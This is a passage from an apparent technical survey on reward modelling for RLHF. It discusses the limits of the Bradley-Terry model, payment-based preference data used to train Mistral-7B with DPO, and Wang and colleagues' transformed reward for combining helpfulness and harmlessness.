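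They also discuss an example by the statistician Leonard Savage. A boy slightly prefers a pony to an ordinary bicycle, and a better bicycle to the pony, but he finds both choices hard. He chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If both close choices split 55 to 45, Bradley-Terry predicts that he will choose the better bicycle only 60% of the time. The two bicycles are easy to compare because they are similar. In the same way, judges may agree about two nearly identical responses and disagree about two very different ones.

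A steeper curve than the logistic could fit these three choices, but no curve could fit them if the example changed slightly. Suppose the boy slightly favours the ordinary bicycle over the pony and still nearly always chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one. The utility gap between the better bicycle and the pony must then be the largest of the three, yet he still hesitates between those two.

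Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, defend the idea that people more often choose what they prefer more strongly. Their theory does not require strength of preference to be a difference between two utilities, so it can accommodate the boy's choices. But they regard the logistic and normal curves as convenient assumptions with little psychological basis. In one of their examples, a risk-seeking person and a risk-averse person order their strengths of preference among three gambles in the same way. A researcher who assumed a normal curve could estimate someone's attitude to risk precisely from choices between these gambles, but that precision would come from the assumed curve.

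Their defence therefore supports using choice frequencies to rank preference strengths, but not to measure them. The measured sizes can differ considerably depending on the curve used. A 99.9% preference is 6.3 times as strong as a 75% preference on the logistic scale, but only 4.6 times as strong on the normal scale. Hamilton and colleagues note, however, that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

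When votes come from many people, a reward gap also reflects how their opinions split. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the fitted score as the result of a rule for combining preferences.

These objections apply to win rate too, since every score that Zhang and Ranganath's theorem allows gives majorities of the same size the same weight. Win rate only limits the credit given for near-unanimous agreement.

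### Asking people how much a difference matters

The direct remedy is to collect data on how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay to replace one response with the other. Annotators reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer per comparison than choosing alone. An ordinary dataset would record one win for each of two comparisons that people valued very differently. In one, a person had asked about common data structures and the rejected response was only a spreadsheet error message, so the improvement was worth 6.34. In the other, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately and one was more formal and informative, an improvement worth 0.13.

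Models trained on payments predicted held-out payments with a 56% smaller mean squared error than models trained on choices. This is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry than it seems, because the models trained on choices had no payment data to learn from. Bradley-Terry's logistic curve describes only the noise in judging a given pair. It doesn't specify how reward gaps vary from one pair to another, so it is compatible with Whitfill and Slocum's observation that the payments do not follow a logistic distribution.

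Their test on a full language model is more informative. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO and with a version of DPO that used the payments.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Agreement weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agreement where responses differed mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

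The payment-trained model agreed with people about equally often overall, but it agreed more often where they cared more and less often on style. A developer who looked only at the unweighted agreement rate would have seen almost no difference.

Payments have their own problems. The method assumes that a dollar is worth the same whatever response a person receives, and the annotators stated their payments but didn't make them. Whitfill and Slocum also suggest dividing each person's payments by their standard deviation, which makes annotators comparable but removes any real difference in how much they care overall.

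Baccelli and Mongin favour a method that needs no money. In a 1955 example by the philosopher Patrick Suppes and his co-author Winet, a housewife has a toaster and a floor waxer and must choose between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows directly which improvement she values more. An annotator could see poor answers to two prompts and choose which one to replace with a better answer. This would compare the importance of different prompts, which ordinary comparisons never do.

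### Rewards that level off

A developer who has only ordinary votes can still limit how much reward a response earns for being far better than a reference answer, for example by training on the transformed reward ln σ(r − r_ref) that Wang and colleagues proposed. In Zhang and Ranganath's terms, this is a win rate with h(p) = ln p, so it is a compromise between reward and win rate within the same family.

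Their justification starts by calling a response good if a judge would prefer it to the reference answer. The aim is a policy that resembles the starting model but returns only good responses. By Bayes' rule, it should return y with probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · P(y is good).

Under a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(score). For this to be proportional to π_ref(y) · P(y is good), the score must be ln P(y is good), which under Bradley-Terry is ln σ(r − r_ref). With a penalty of strength τ, the same score gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y) · P(y is good)^(1/τ).

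Suppose the starting model returns A, B and C equally often and the reference answer is B. The chances of being good are 1/3, 1/2 and 9/11, so the new policy returns the three responses 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. Training on the ordinary reward with τ = 1 would give 8%, 17% and 75%. The two methods differ more when the responses are already excellent. If one response beats the reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, training on the ordinary reward with τ = 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01.

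The transformation also changes how a developer combines separate goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose one response beats its reference answer 90% of the time on each goal, and another beats its reference 45% of the time on the first goal and 99% on the second. Adding the ordinary rewards gives both responses the same total lead over their references, 4.39, because the second response's high score on one goal makes up for its low score on the other. Adding the transformed rewards gives the logarithm of the chance that a response beats its reference on both goals, if the two judgments are independent. That chance is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second, so the first scores higher. Adding the two win rates would also put the first response ahead.

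Wang and colleagues tested the combination by counting how many responses beat the starting model's median on both goals. The transformed rewards did better than a weighted sum of ordinary rewards, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 draws. The advantage appeared even when the trained model was still close to the starting model and had little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model, which suggests that combining the goals differently helped in itself. The advantage was much larger further from the starting model, where such exploitation was more serious.

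Later results for objectives that level off are mixed. Xu and colleagues' system did better than standard RLHF, but the average logarithm had no consistent advantage in Zhang and Ranganath's experiment. Zhang and Ranganath compared each response with a random one from the starting model, a weaker reference than the one Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness. With a weaker reference, the score levels off earlier, so further improvements raise it less.
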